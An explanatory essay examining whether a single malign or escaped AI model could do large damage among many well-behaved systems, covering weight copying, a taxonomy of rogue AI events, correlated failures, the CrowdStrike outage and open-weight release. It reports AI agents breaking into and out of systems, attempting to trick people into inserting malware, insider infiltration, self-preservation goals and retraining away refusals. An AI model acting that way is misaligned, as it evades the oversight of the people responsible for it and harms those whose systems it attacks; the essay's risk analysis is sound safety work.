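# The danger from one malign or escaped AI model in a world of many AI systems

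## What the argument claims

One argument in AI safety is that a single malign AI model could do serious damage even in a world where nearly all other AI systems behave well. A malign model is one that pursues harmful ends, whether because somebody built it that way, somebody altered it later, or its training went wrong without anyone noticing. A trained model is a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it, so one malign model can become a great many that nobody can call back.

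That short version packs together several claims that rest on very different evidence, and it uses a few words in a technical sense.

### Models, weights, copies and agents

A chatbot or a coding assistant runs on a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or sound and computes a response. Two models of the same design differ only in their weights, the numbers inside the function. Developers train a model by running it over enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights a little after each batch to bring the output closer to the desired one. They then save the weights in a file. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

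Anyone who has the file containing a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model. Each running or stored instance counts as a copy, and all copies are identical. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett's figures are 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips AI companies use for this work) to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, and a single cluster of only a few GPUs to run it afterwards. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, while running the model takes about two per weight for every token it reads or writes. Training on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes as much computation as 30 billion exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, whatever the number of weights. Developers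 have to spread that work over thousands of chips to finish within months. Running the trained model requires only enough chips to hold the weights in memory and answer at a tolerable speed.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that a single trained model could work as hundreds of thousands of instances at once, because separate conversations can run side by side. This takes large data centres, which some companies have and anyone else would first have to find. The figure therefore doesn't apply to a thief with one small cluster, though people sometimes read it that way. The model file is easy to copy, but hardware limits how many copies can work at the same time.

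An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* lists the usual tools as email, a web browser, and the ability to write code and operate other software. An agent can therefore affect one company's servers while its weights are stored on another's. Overlooking this causes a good deal of confusion about escaped AI.

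### Four events behind the phrase “rogue AI”

Since the summer of 2026 the press has used “rogue AI” for events that have little in common. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts them into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape, and infiltration from inside an organisation. It classes the first two as things AI systems have already done and the last two as hypothetical, though perhaps near. It sensibly leaves aside why a system misbehaves, because people disagree most about motive. For example, Alan Woodward, a computer security academic, told Scientific American that the best-known case, the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, was not really an AI running amok. People can say exactly which systems the agents entered whether or not they agree with him.

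Breaking in means gaining access to someone else's system without permission, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this every day, and Sourbut puts the worldwide damage in the trillions of dollars a year. He still calls it largely manageable, because much of defence consists of finding holes as soon as attackers do and closing them. AI systems have also tried trickery. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, published in August 2026, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw attempts to trick people into inserting malware into an open-source software project while it was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

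A breakout occurs when an agent escapes the computing environment it was meant to stay in. It often accompanies a break-in, as at Hugging Face, but neither requires the other. If a developer gives an agent internet access for its work, the agent can attack an outside company without breaking out.

Full escape is a model running on hardware that neither its developer nor any other authorised operator controls. An agent that has only broken out may have access to other people's servers, but its model still runs on its developer's chips, so the developer can end the run, as OpenAI did with its agents in July. Once the weights run elsewhere, the developer can no longer do this. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* adds that OpenAI's agents earned nothing and bought no computing power, so somebody else was paying for every machine they used.

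Infiltration does not require an AI system to escape. The system abuses a position that an organisation has given it, with its own passwords and duties. *I'm Sorry Dave*, a 2025 paper on AI insider risk, observes that organisations are giving AI tools people's tasks. It finds no meaningful exchange between the people who build these tools and specialists in personnel security, who have worked for decades on the problem of trusted employees who betray that trust. An AI company may have the most to lose. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, worries that AI agents coordinating without permission could establish a lasting foothold inside one, even if each agent mostly considers only its current task. That would be serious even if no files left the company, though agents with a foothold near the model weights would also be well placed to send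 them out.

Sourbut's division is more useful than other schemes for an argument about copies that nobody can call back, because it isolates the event after which the developer can no longer shut the model down. The Institute for Security and Technology grades incidents by severity, and its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three of the summer's cases at Level 2 of its Loss of Control Risk Schema. A United Nations scientific panel, as reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Both are reasonable ways to judge how bad an incident was.

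### Models that people spread, and models that spread themselves

A harmful model can end up on a million computers without any of those four events, because people can put it there. A developer might publish the weights, an employee might leak them, or a foreign intelligence service might steal them. People who want the model can then copy and share the file, as they do with films and software, without the model doing anything to spread itself.

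A self-replicating model installs working copies of itself on other machines without human help. It needs the skills to gain access to a machine with suitable chips, move a very large file there, start it up, and keep the owner from noticing. A model that people spread may be quite incompetent, but it depends on there being people who want it. Laws and hosting platforms can slow down people who share files, but machine security and the scarcity of good chips matter more for limiting self-replication.

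Barnett lists the release of catastrophically dangerous models and the release of autonomous models as separate ways governments could lose the option of restraint. He rates both as almost impossible to reverse. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, would substantially help to develop a model that can, or could be modified into either kind. A model may therefore behave well when its developer publishes it and still meet this definition.

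The cases can also merge, with people starting the spread and the model continuing it. Bengio suggests that an AI system might acquire a strong goal of self-preservation simply because a small minority of people, who would welcome AI overlords, gave it one.

Keeping the two versions separate avoids a lot of misunderstanding. Showing that no model has ever kept itself running on stolen machines answers only the self-replicating version. The many copies of open-weight models on private disks are not evidence that a model could keep itself running after escaping.

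### Where the idea comes from

The idea that one bad actor might be enough to cause a catastrophe predates today's AI systems. Its best-known statement is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

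Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual history called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb from it required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. He argues that secrecy would fail, because other physicists would discover the method or somebody would leak it. Even if a government closed physics departments and confiscated batteries, it would miss some. Eventually extortionists, fanatics, or people who wanted to see what would happen would start destroying cities.

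Bostrom's general hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing forbidden things, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary widely enough to include an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

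The residual matters when many people have the means to do something terrible. If *N* people have the means, and each independently has a small chance *p* of wanting to use them, the chance that at least one of them wants to is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* stays at one in a million, that chance is about 0.1 per cent with a thousand people and above 99.99 per cent with ten million.

In Bostrom's “easy nukes” scenario, one bomber destroys one city, and civilisation is devastated because there are hundreds of bombers. Bostrom says a single person might well be unable to do this alone, since planting hundreds of bombs without getting caught would still be very difficult. In his “moderately easy bio-doom” scenario, one group is enough. Five semi-skilled people work for a year on a biological agent, and releasing it at a single point kills billions. If the same five people spent the year making a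 nuclear device instead, that might not amount to a civilisational vulnerability. The more harm a single incident does, the harder it can be to bring about and still threaten civilisation.

A copyable AI model falls between these scenarios. As in bio-doom, one person can put the same capability in a great many places with a single release. Each copy may then have only a modest effect, closer to that of one of the nukes or much smaller. Unlike with Bostrom's glass and batteries, the bad motive could also come from the tool itself.

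Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and saw dangers in relying too much on governance as the cure. His doubt applies directly to AI. Even if the urn contains a black ball, a given AI model may not be one, depending on what it can do.

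### The four premises

Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Some harmful model will leave its developer's control.
2. Its copies will persist.
3. They can do large damage.
4. Other AI systems and human defenders will not stop them in time.

Together, these premises imply that one malign model could do great damage in a world of mostly good ones. The conclusion doesn't follow if any of them is removed. A harmful model that never leaves its developer's control may wreck the developer, but that is a different problem. If the authorities could find and delete every copy within a week, the harm would last a week. Copies that persist but are weak would only be a nuisance. If defenders fix vulnerabilities faster than the copies can exploit them, even dangerous copies may do little damage.

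All four premises also have to hold of the same model, but the evidence for different premises tends to come from different models. The best evidence for persistence comes from open-weight models, while the best evidence of dangerous skill usually comes from closed models, which are generally more capable. Combining this evidence proves nothing unless one model has both properties.

The probability of the conclusion is the product of the probabilities of the premises, so moderate doubts about several premises can make it much less likely. Suppose premises 1 and 2 each have a probability of 95 per cent, and premises 3 and 4 each have a probability of 30 per cent, in each case assuming that the earlier premises hold. The conclusion would then have a probability of about 8 per cent, which is high for a catastrophe but still means it probably won't happen. Each probability has to assume the earlier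 premises because the premises affect one another. Developers have more reason to guard a model that is strong enough to do great damage, which makes premise 1 less likely. If such a model gets out anyway, its strength makes it harder to stop.

The good behaviour of most models does little to weaken premise 1. If 5,000 models are in circulation and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful, the formula above gives a probability of more than 99 per cent that at least one is harmful. A developer also cannot rely on an open-weight model to remain well behaved, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it. Premise 2 concerns files and disks, and premise 3 concerns what this one model can do, so the behaviour of other models does not affect either premise.

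Other AI systems do bear on premise 4, but their good behaviour is not enough to defeat it. To do that, they must actively defend potential targets, not just refuse to help attackers. People must have deployed them in the right places and given them permission to act, and the systems must be fast and capable enough to make a difference. Even if well-behaved AI systems were everywhere, hospitals could still be running unpatched software. The good conduct of most models makes such a defence possible, but the claim that the defence exists needs separate evidence.

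The argument also needs a figure for “large damage”, and people who use it have very different ones in mind. Bostrom's threshold is close to the end of civilisation. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses a lower one in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. He warns that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control. He puts the possible losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. “Persistent” corresponds to premise 2 and the dollar figure to premise 3, but he assumes that the swarm gets loose and that nobody stops it. Amodei knows what his company's models can do, but he is also arguing for a policy, and the warning as quoted doesn't show how he arrived at his forecast.

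### A weak model with a million downloads

Suppose someone has trained a model to write scam messages and simple malware. It is mediocre at both, and a million people have downloaded it. Premise 1 plainly holds. Premise 2 holds about as firmly as it could, since no authority is going to find and delete a million files on private disks.

Whether the model meets premise 3 depends on how many people misuse it and how much damage each of them adds. Suppose a million people download it, one in a thousand uses it for fraud, and each of those thousand does $10,000 of damage that they could not have done without it. The total is $10 million. If cybercrime already does $1 trillion of damage a year, the low end of Sourbut's figure, that is an increase of a thousandth of one per cent. These inputs are invented, but even a hundred times more damage would come to $1 billion, which is a serious crime wave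 and far short of a catastrophe. To add $1 trillion, each of the thousand would have to do $1 billion of damage, and a mediocre model does not make that possible. So the model probably fails premise 3, even though it is malign, has escaped all control, and will exist more or less for ever.

Multiplying the harm per user by the number of downloads assumes many small harms that add up. Bostrom's biological case does not work like that. If a model gave real help towards a weapon that needs only one release, one user in a million would be enough, even if the model were mediocre at everything else. The number of downloads, whether high or low, is therefore a poor guide to danger.

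A model judged weak now may become dangerous later. People who have downloaded its weights can retrain it, connect it to better tools and run it on cheaper chips. Barnett's broad definition of a dangerous model addresses this by including a clause about modification. A model that fails premise 3 one year may satisfy it in another, and by then it will be too late to do anything about premises 1 and 2.

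## How this danger differs from individual AI accidents

Much of the harm that AI systems have done so far came from one system failing in one place. Air Canada's chatbot misled a passenger, for example, and it cost the airline CAD 812, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank. An individual accident like this has five convenient properties:

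- It doesn't make another airline's chatbot any likelier to fail.
- The harm can't grow beyond what the chatbot's job allows.
- It ends when the airline switches the chatbot off.
- The cause stays the same while engineers look for it.
- The airline, and anyone who reads about the case, can do better next time.

A faulty AI controller at a chemical plant could kill more people than a mediocre malign model ever would. But what is in the plant and who lives nearby would limit the harm, while a malign model with copies in many hands may have no such limits.

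### A million copies and a one-in-a-million failure

Suppose a million copies of a model are at work, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of a failure that costs $1 million. On average, one copy will fail each day, so the expected loss is $1 million a day.

If the failures are independent, the number in a day very nearly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so the chance of exactly *k* failures is *e*⁻¹/*k*!. That gives a 37 per cent chance of none, 37 per cent of one and 18 per cent of two. The chance of more than ten, found by adding the terms from *k* = 11 onwards, is about 1 in 100 million, or one day in roughly 270,000 years.

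Now suppose the copies share a flaw, so that each day there is a one-in-a-million chance that all of them fail, and otherwise none do. The expected loss is still $1 million a day, a millionth of $1 trillion. But on almost every day nothing is lost, and on a day when the copies fail, the loss is $1 trillion, close to one per cent of a year's world output.

If failures are independent, past records give a roughly accurate estimate of the average loss, because about 365 failures occur each year, usually between 330 and 400. With the shared flaw, there is a 99.6 per cent chance that ten years of records will contain no failures. The measured average would then be zero, although the true average is $1 million a day.

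Incident counts are misleading in the same way. Even if the shared failure had a daily chance of 1 in 1,200, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of a decade without it. Ten years without the failure therefore aren't enough to reliably distinguish that rate from one in a million, although the expected loss is about $300 billion a year at the higher rate and $365 million at the lower. Counting also can't show whether a repair has made the shared failure less likely. If engineers halve the failure rate of the independent copies, they will notice within a couple of months, because the yearly count drops from about 365 to about 183, but halving the chance of the shared failure lengthens the average wait from 2,700 years to 5,500, which is far too long to observe.

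Insurance depends on pooling many separate risks. If the owner of each independent copy pays $365 a year plus a margin, the insurer collects about what it pays out, and a reserve of another $100 million covers the claims in practically any year. For the shared flaw, $365 is also the mathematically fair price. But the insurer would collect premiums for an average of 2,700 years before the $1 trillion claim arrived, and could pay it only if it had saved nearly all of them. Signing up more customers makes this worse, because each one adds $1 million to the same claim.

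Some insurers distinguish individual AI accidents from failures that affect many policyholders at once. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using six criteria that include independent losses and a limited maximum loss. Hallucination, where a model states something false as fact, met all six. The dependence of many firms on a few underlying models failed the criteria for independence, maximum loss and affordability. They found no product that publicly offers to cover losses that accumulate across policyholders, though they worked mostly from public statements rather than contracts. Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb will cover certain AI incidents but excludes events that could be "widespread". CSIS points out that private insurers covered nuclear accidents and terrorism only once the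 US government agreed to take on the largest losses.

Real individual accidents vary more in cost than those in the example. The AI losses that CSIS lists range from Air Canada's CAD 812 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. With that much variation, it takes many accidents to estimate the average cost reliably, but the data do accumulate.

### How often AI models fail together

Most real collections of AI systems lie somewhere between full independence and a fully shared flaw. A standard formula, which Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, apply to AI forecasters, converts correlated units into an equivalent number of independent ones:

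*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of copies and *ρ* is the correlation between the failures of any two. A million copies count as a million independent copies if *ρ* = 0, as about 100 if *ρ* = 0.01, and as one if *ρ* = 1. Even a slight tendency to fail together therefore removes most of the protection that comes from having many copies.

Researchers call the general problem algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a crop that everybody has planted. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, accept that worry about sudden shocks but argue that monoculture can do harm even without them. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each can use its own recruiter or buy a ranking that is more accurate but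 identical for both. If both buy the ranking, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on a list whose mistakes the first firm has also relied on, whereas its own recruiter would have assessed the candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the rankings' errors, each firm can be better off buying the more accurate ranking whatever the other does, even though the two hires together are worse than if both firms had kept their recruiters.

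The everyday loss from monoculture may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on it for one class of hiring markets and concludes that monoculture there “seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare”. For malign models, the shocks matter much more than slightly worse hires, and neither paper estimates how likely the shocks are.

There is good evidence that language models make the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues had copies of a small Llama model bet on the answers to two-choice questions. A model picks its words partly at random, so the copies didn't always agree, but their errors correlated at about 0.70. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and going from 5 copies to 40 did not clearly improve accuracy. The correlation was still about 0.40 between models from four different families.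 The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have raised these correlations.

Larger models' errors don't seem to be any less correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance, and the more accurate models had more correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

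A different brand name is weak evidence that a model has different weaknesses. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well the answers of 38 models compress together, which is a sign of shared patterns in the text, and then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. After a correction for chance, the pairs with the least similar text had about half as much shared error as the pairs with the most similar text. A company that buys a second model as a backup might do better to test for shared errors than to rely on the models having different suppliers.

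All these tests put the same questions to every model, but ordinary work doesn't. A million copies serving different customers will run into any given trap at different times, so their failures will look nearly independent. They will fail together only if something exposes them all to the same trigger, such as a faulty update, a web page that every agent reads, an attacker who tries one trick everywhere, or a date that activates a hidden flaw someone planted in the training data. Until then, the copies can build up a long record of small, scattered failures that looks reassuring.

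### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an accidental flaw in shared software crashed computers around the world. The software was made by CrowdStrike, a security company, and watches customers' machines for intrusions. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a configuration file at 04:09 UTC that was meant to help detect new attack techniques. The file contained bad data, which an automatic check had missed because of a bug. When the software loaded the file on a Windows machine, it tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed.

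CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The outage still grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, because CrowdStrike's customers include many companies that run critical services.

The company had released four earlier files of the same type without problems, and it cites this as one reason it trusted the new one. Those four successes were weak evidence that the fifth file would work, just as a decade without failures is weak evidence that a rare shared failure won't happen.

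Recovery was still fairly quick. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99 per cent of the affected type of software was back online by 29 July. Several things made this possible. The file came from one company, which could stop sending it. Machines that were offline during the 78 minutes were unaffected, as were all Mac and Linux machines. There was a known repair, which GeekWire describes as starting the machine in safe mode and deleting the file. Withdrawing the file didn't fix machines that had already crashed, so the damage lasted for days, but it kept the number of broken machines from growing. Everyone involved also wanted the problem fixed. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to it and worked with Google and Amazon, and nobody had any reason to hide copies of the faulty file and reinstall them.

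Some people might have a reason to keep a malign model running, and once its weights are on private disks, there is no single source to correct. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, describes the fear that operators will shut a model down in some places and it will turn up again in Russia. He calls this completely unrealistic for now because the most capable models need massive data centres. His objection applies to a model that spreads itself, but people who have downloaded a smaller model can restart it whenever they like.

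The faulty file also stayed the same while people worked on it, so one repair worked for everybody. A malign agent can try a second way in after defenders close the first. Its weights don't change by themselves, but it can respond to what it observes during a task, and people can retrain it between tasks. Past frequencies are less useful for predicting its attacks than for predicting ordinary faults, because a successful defence changes what the attacker does next.

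After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to release update files in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and to let customers choose when to install them. Learning from failure in this way works because the original failure is over by the time the changes take effect. If a malign model has already spread, similar changes may keep the next one from getting out, but they won't remove the existing copies.

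### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, write that AI risks are usually divided into misuse, where people use AI unethically or maliciously, and accidents, where an AI system behaves in unintended ways. They argue that both categories describe only the last step in a causal chain. They add a structural perspective, which covers how technology changes people's surroundings and incentives, and how those incentives in turn shape the technology.

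Engineers had switched off the emergency brake on the Uber self-driving car that was in a fatal crash in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash, although the crash looked like an accident caused by poor machine vision. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

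A single malign model can result from misuse, an accident or structural causes. Suppose a model is breaking into hospital computers. If a criminal retrained it to do this, it is misuse. If its developer unknowingly rewarded the wrong behaviour in training, it is an accident. If several developers were racing to publish and each cut its testing short to keep up, the cause is structural. All three can be true of the same model, and the hospital faces the same immediate problem in each case.

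The word "accident" can be confusing here because Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it for a cause, while an individual accident, meaning one bounded failure in one place, is defined by its consequences. A model that turned malign through faulty training is an accident in their sense, but once it has spread, it is no longer an individual accident.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how much people can argue about causes. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia, told Gulf News that OpenAI's agents did exactly what their training had rewarded and that the security of the test environment was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called it negligence. The attack counts as an accident under the 2019 definition because OpenAI didn't intend it, but both men think the important mistake came before the agents acted.

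The distinction matters most for prevention. Limits on access help against misuse, and better testing helps against accidents. If the cause is structural, stopping one developer does little, because with thousands of models in circulation, the chance that at least one is harmful stays almost the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural causes to those of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

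### Cases in between

Plenty of possible events have some of the five properties and lack others.

| | Individual accident | CrowdStrike outage | 1988 Internet Worm | Malign model inside one firm | Malign model copied widely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are failures independent? | Mostly | No | No | Not within the firm | No |
| What bounds the harm? | The system's job | The machines that received the file | The machines it could infect | What the firm's systems can reach | Its abilities, hardware and defences |
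| Does switching off one system end it? | Yes | It stops new crashes | No | Yes, if the firm runs only one copy | No |
| Does the cause adapt? | No | No | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Can people learn by trial and error? | Yes | Yes, at high cost | Yes, at high cost | Usually | Mainly for the next model |

The Internet Worm was a program that copied itself from machine to machine faster than the student who released it had expected. Muffett's blog post *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, which borrows Microsoft's title, puts the number of infected computers at up to 6,000 of the 60,000 then on the internet. That is a far larger share than the CrowdStrike outage affected. The accident cascaded, and switching off one infected machine did not help the others. But the program could not invent new ways to break in, so a repair that worked once kept working.

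A malign model confined to one firm resembles a dishonest employee. Suppose a bank uses an agent to check payments, and the agent quietly diverts some of them. Unlike an ordinary fault, it may change its methods when auditors look more closely. The bank can still cut off the agent's access, and the loss can't easily exceed the money within its reach. These limits are weaker if the firm is an AI developer whose agents can get at model weights, or a supplier whose software runs at thousands of other companies. If a thousand banks have bought the same agent, the loss at each bank is still limited, but all of them are exposed to the same failure.

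The independence of failures doesn't fully explain how this danger differs from individual AI accidents. The CrowdStrike failures all had the same cause, yet the outage was nearly over in ten days. Dangerous cases combine a shared cause with copies that nobody can switch off, and they are worse if the cause adapts. A widely copied model that nobody can switch off can still do only modest harm if it has little ability, so these properties alone don't determine how much damage to expect.

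### The harms already on record

A critic could say that attention to possible trillion-dollar losses in a single day takes time and money away from people whom AI is harming now, especially since the one-in-a-million chance of a shared failure is an invented number. CSIS cites the Stanford AI Index, which tracked 362 AI-related incidents in 2025, 55 per cent more than in 2024, and an estimate of about 800 consumer lawsuits over AI against US businesses in the same year. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who impersonated its executives with deepfakes. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI.

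The critic can also argue that existing institutions handle the frequent harms much less well than the insurance example suggests, because US state commissioners have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. The critic can add that some warnings about extreme harms come from people with something to sell. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, has published a scenario in which one severe event causes about $100 billion of direct damage. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that the firm has a commercial interest and that the figure is not a forecast.

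None of this shows that a large shared failure is unlikely. The 362 incidents are evidence about failures that happen often, but they provide very little evidence about a failure that would happen once. Similarly, the shared flaw in the example could exist through years of scattered small losses. Frequent harms also give courts and engineers repeated chances to correct their mistakes. But if nobody can withdraw a model after it spreads, much of the preparation has to come before the first case.

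This reply doesn't show that the rare event should get as much money as the frequent ones. The two expected losses were equal only because the example assigned the same probability to both. If the true chance of the shared failure is one in a billion per day, its expected loss is $1,000 a day, and on that measure the frequent harms should get almost everything. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected loss is $100 million a day. An incident count isn't enough to estimate this probability, so the estimate has to come from evidence about how a harmful model might escape, persist and do damage.

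Spending on a national database of AI incidents would help with both ordinary and shared failures. CSIS proposes one modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of near misses and unsafe situations. The database would give insurers the loss figures they lack for ordinary failures, and its reports of near misses may be the only data on shared failures that arrive in time to act on.

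## How a harmful model could leave its developer's control

Premise 1 requires only one harmful model to leave its developer's control. The developer might publish the weights, as developers often do, or somebody might steal or leak them. At least one well-known model has leaked. A model that many people have already adopted might contain a hidden flaw, and researchers have planted such flaws in small models as an experiment. An agent might also break out and take its weights with it. Agents have broken out, but no company has reported one that took its weights.

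### Open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up control of the model, so premise 1 then depends only on whether the model is harmful.

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it until the refusals stop. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". In Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier claims that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can't have guardrails at all. It can have them, since an open-weight model may refuse requests as released, and that stops people who don't modify it. But one person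 who does can publish the modified version for everyone else.

The developer of a closed model can see how its customers use it. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported their accounts. If the same people had been running an open-weight model on their own hardware, the developer could not have inspected their conversations or cut off their access.

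It is less clear how harmful the best open-weight models could be. Schneier thinks the American companies lead them by at most a few months. He points to Aisle, a Czech company that reproduced the results of Anthropic's Mythos model in finding software vulnerabilities. Aisle used a smaller, cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness, the software that connects a model to its inputs and tools. That result covers one kind of task, so it doesn't show that small models match Mythos in general. Moonshot concedes that its Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it claims better results on some tasks.

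People often have good reasons to publish model weights. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, partly because defenders need them. Shortly before, safeguards on the leading closed models had blocked Hugging Face from analysing the attack by OpenAI's agents, so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead. A well-informed, well-meaning developer can therefore still decide to publish a dangerous model.

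### One developer out of thirty

Suppose thirty developers each have a model that would be harmful in the wrong hands, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of releasing or losing it. The formula for the apocalyptic residual also gives the chance that at least one of the thirty does so within a year:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45 per cent.

Over five years, the chance is 95 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.2 per cent, the chance over one year is only about 6 per cent.

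Real developers also differ in how likely they are to lose control of a harmful model. If 29 of them each have a 0.1 per cent chance and the last has a 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one loses control is about 32 per cent. Making the 29 careful developers perfect would only lower it to 30 per cent. The industry's average level of security is therefore not very informative.

Correlation made the shared flaw in a million copies more dangerous, but here it lowers the chance that at least one developer loses its model. Suppose that in one year out of ten, attackers discover a weakness in software that all thirty developers use, and each developer's chance of losing its model rises to 11 per cent. In other years the chance is 1 per cent. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one loss in a year is 33 per cent, compared with 45 per cent if losses were independent.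 If all thirty always lost their models together or not at all, it would be 2 per cent. The expected number of losses is 0.6 a year in each case, so when fewer years have losses, more models are lost in each of those years. One loss is enough for the argument, so assuming independence overstates the probability of premise 1 if developers tend to fail together.

Decisions to publish are also subject to what Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When several well-meaning parties can each take an action alone, and each judges for itself whether the action is a good idea, the action happens if the most optimistic of them favours it. That party's judgement is likely to be too optimistic.

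For example, suppose that publishing a certain model would do one unit of net harm. Five developers, none of them reckless or malicious, each estimate the effect, and each publishes if it estimates a net benefit. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer would wrongly publish 16 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of the five would do so is 58 per cent. With thirty developers, it is 99 per cent. If publication would do two units of harm, a single developer would wrongly publish only 2.3 per cent of the time, but at least one of thirty would still do so half the time.

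Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, under which a party that could act alone should give weight to what the others would do. Suppose the five developers publish only when a majority of them favour it. If publication would do one unit of harm, they wrongly publish 3 per cent of the time instead of 58. If it would do one unit of good, they wrongly hold back only 3 per cent of the time.

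The remedy assumes that developers can learn one another's estimates and that they care about the same outcome. The second assumption fails when a company earns money from publishing while strangers bear the harm, because the company then has a different goal rather than a mistaken estimate. Developers' errors are probably correlated, since they read much of the same research, and this weakens the curse. If each party has a veto, the bias reverses, because the most pessimistic one can block something good.

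### Theft and leaks

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and the file spread. One person's leak was enough to end Meta's control over who got the model. However, LLaMA was far weaker than today's models, and Meta later published the weights of the next version itself.

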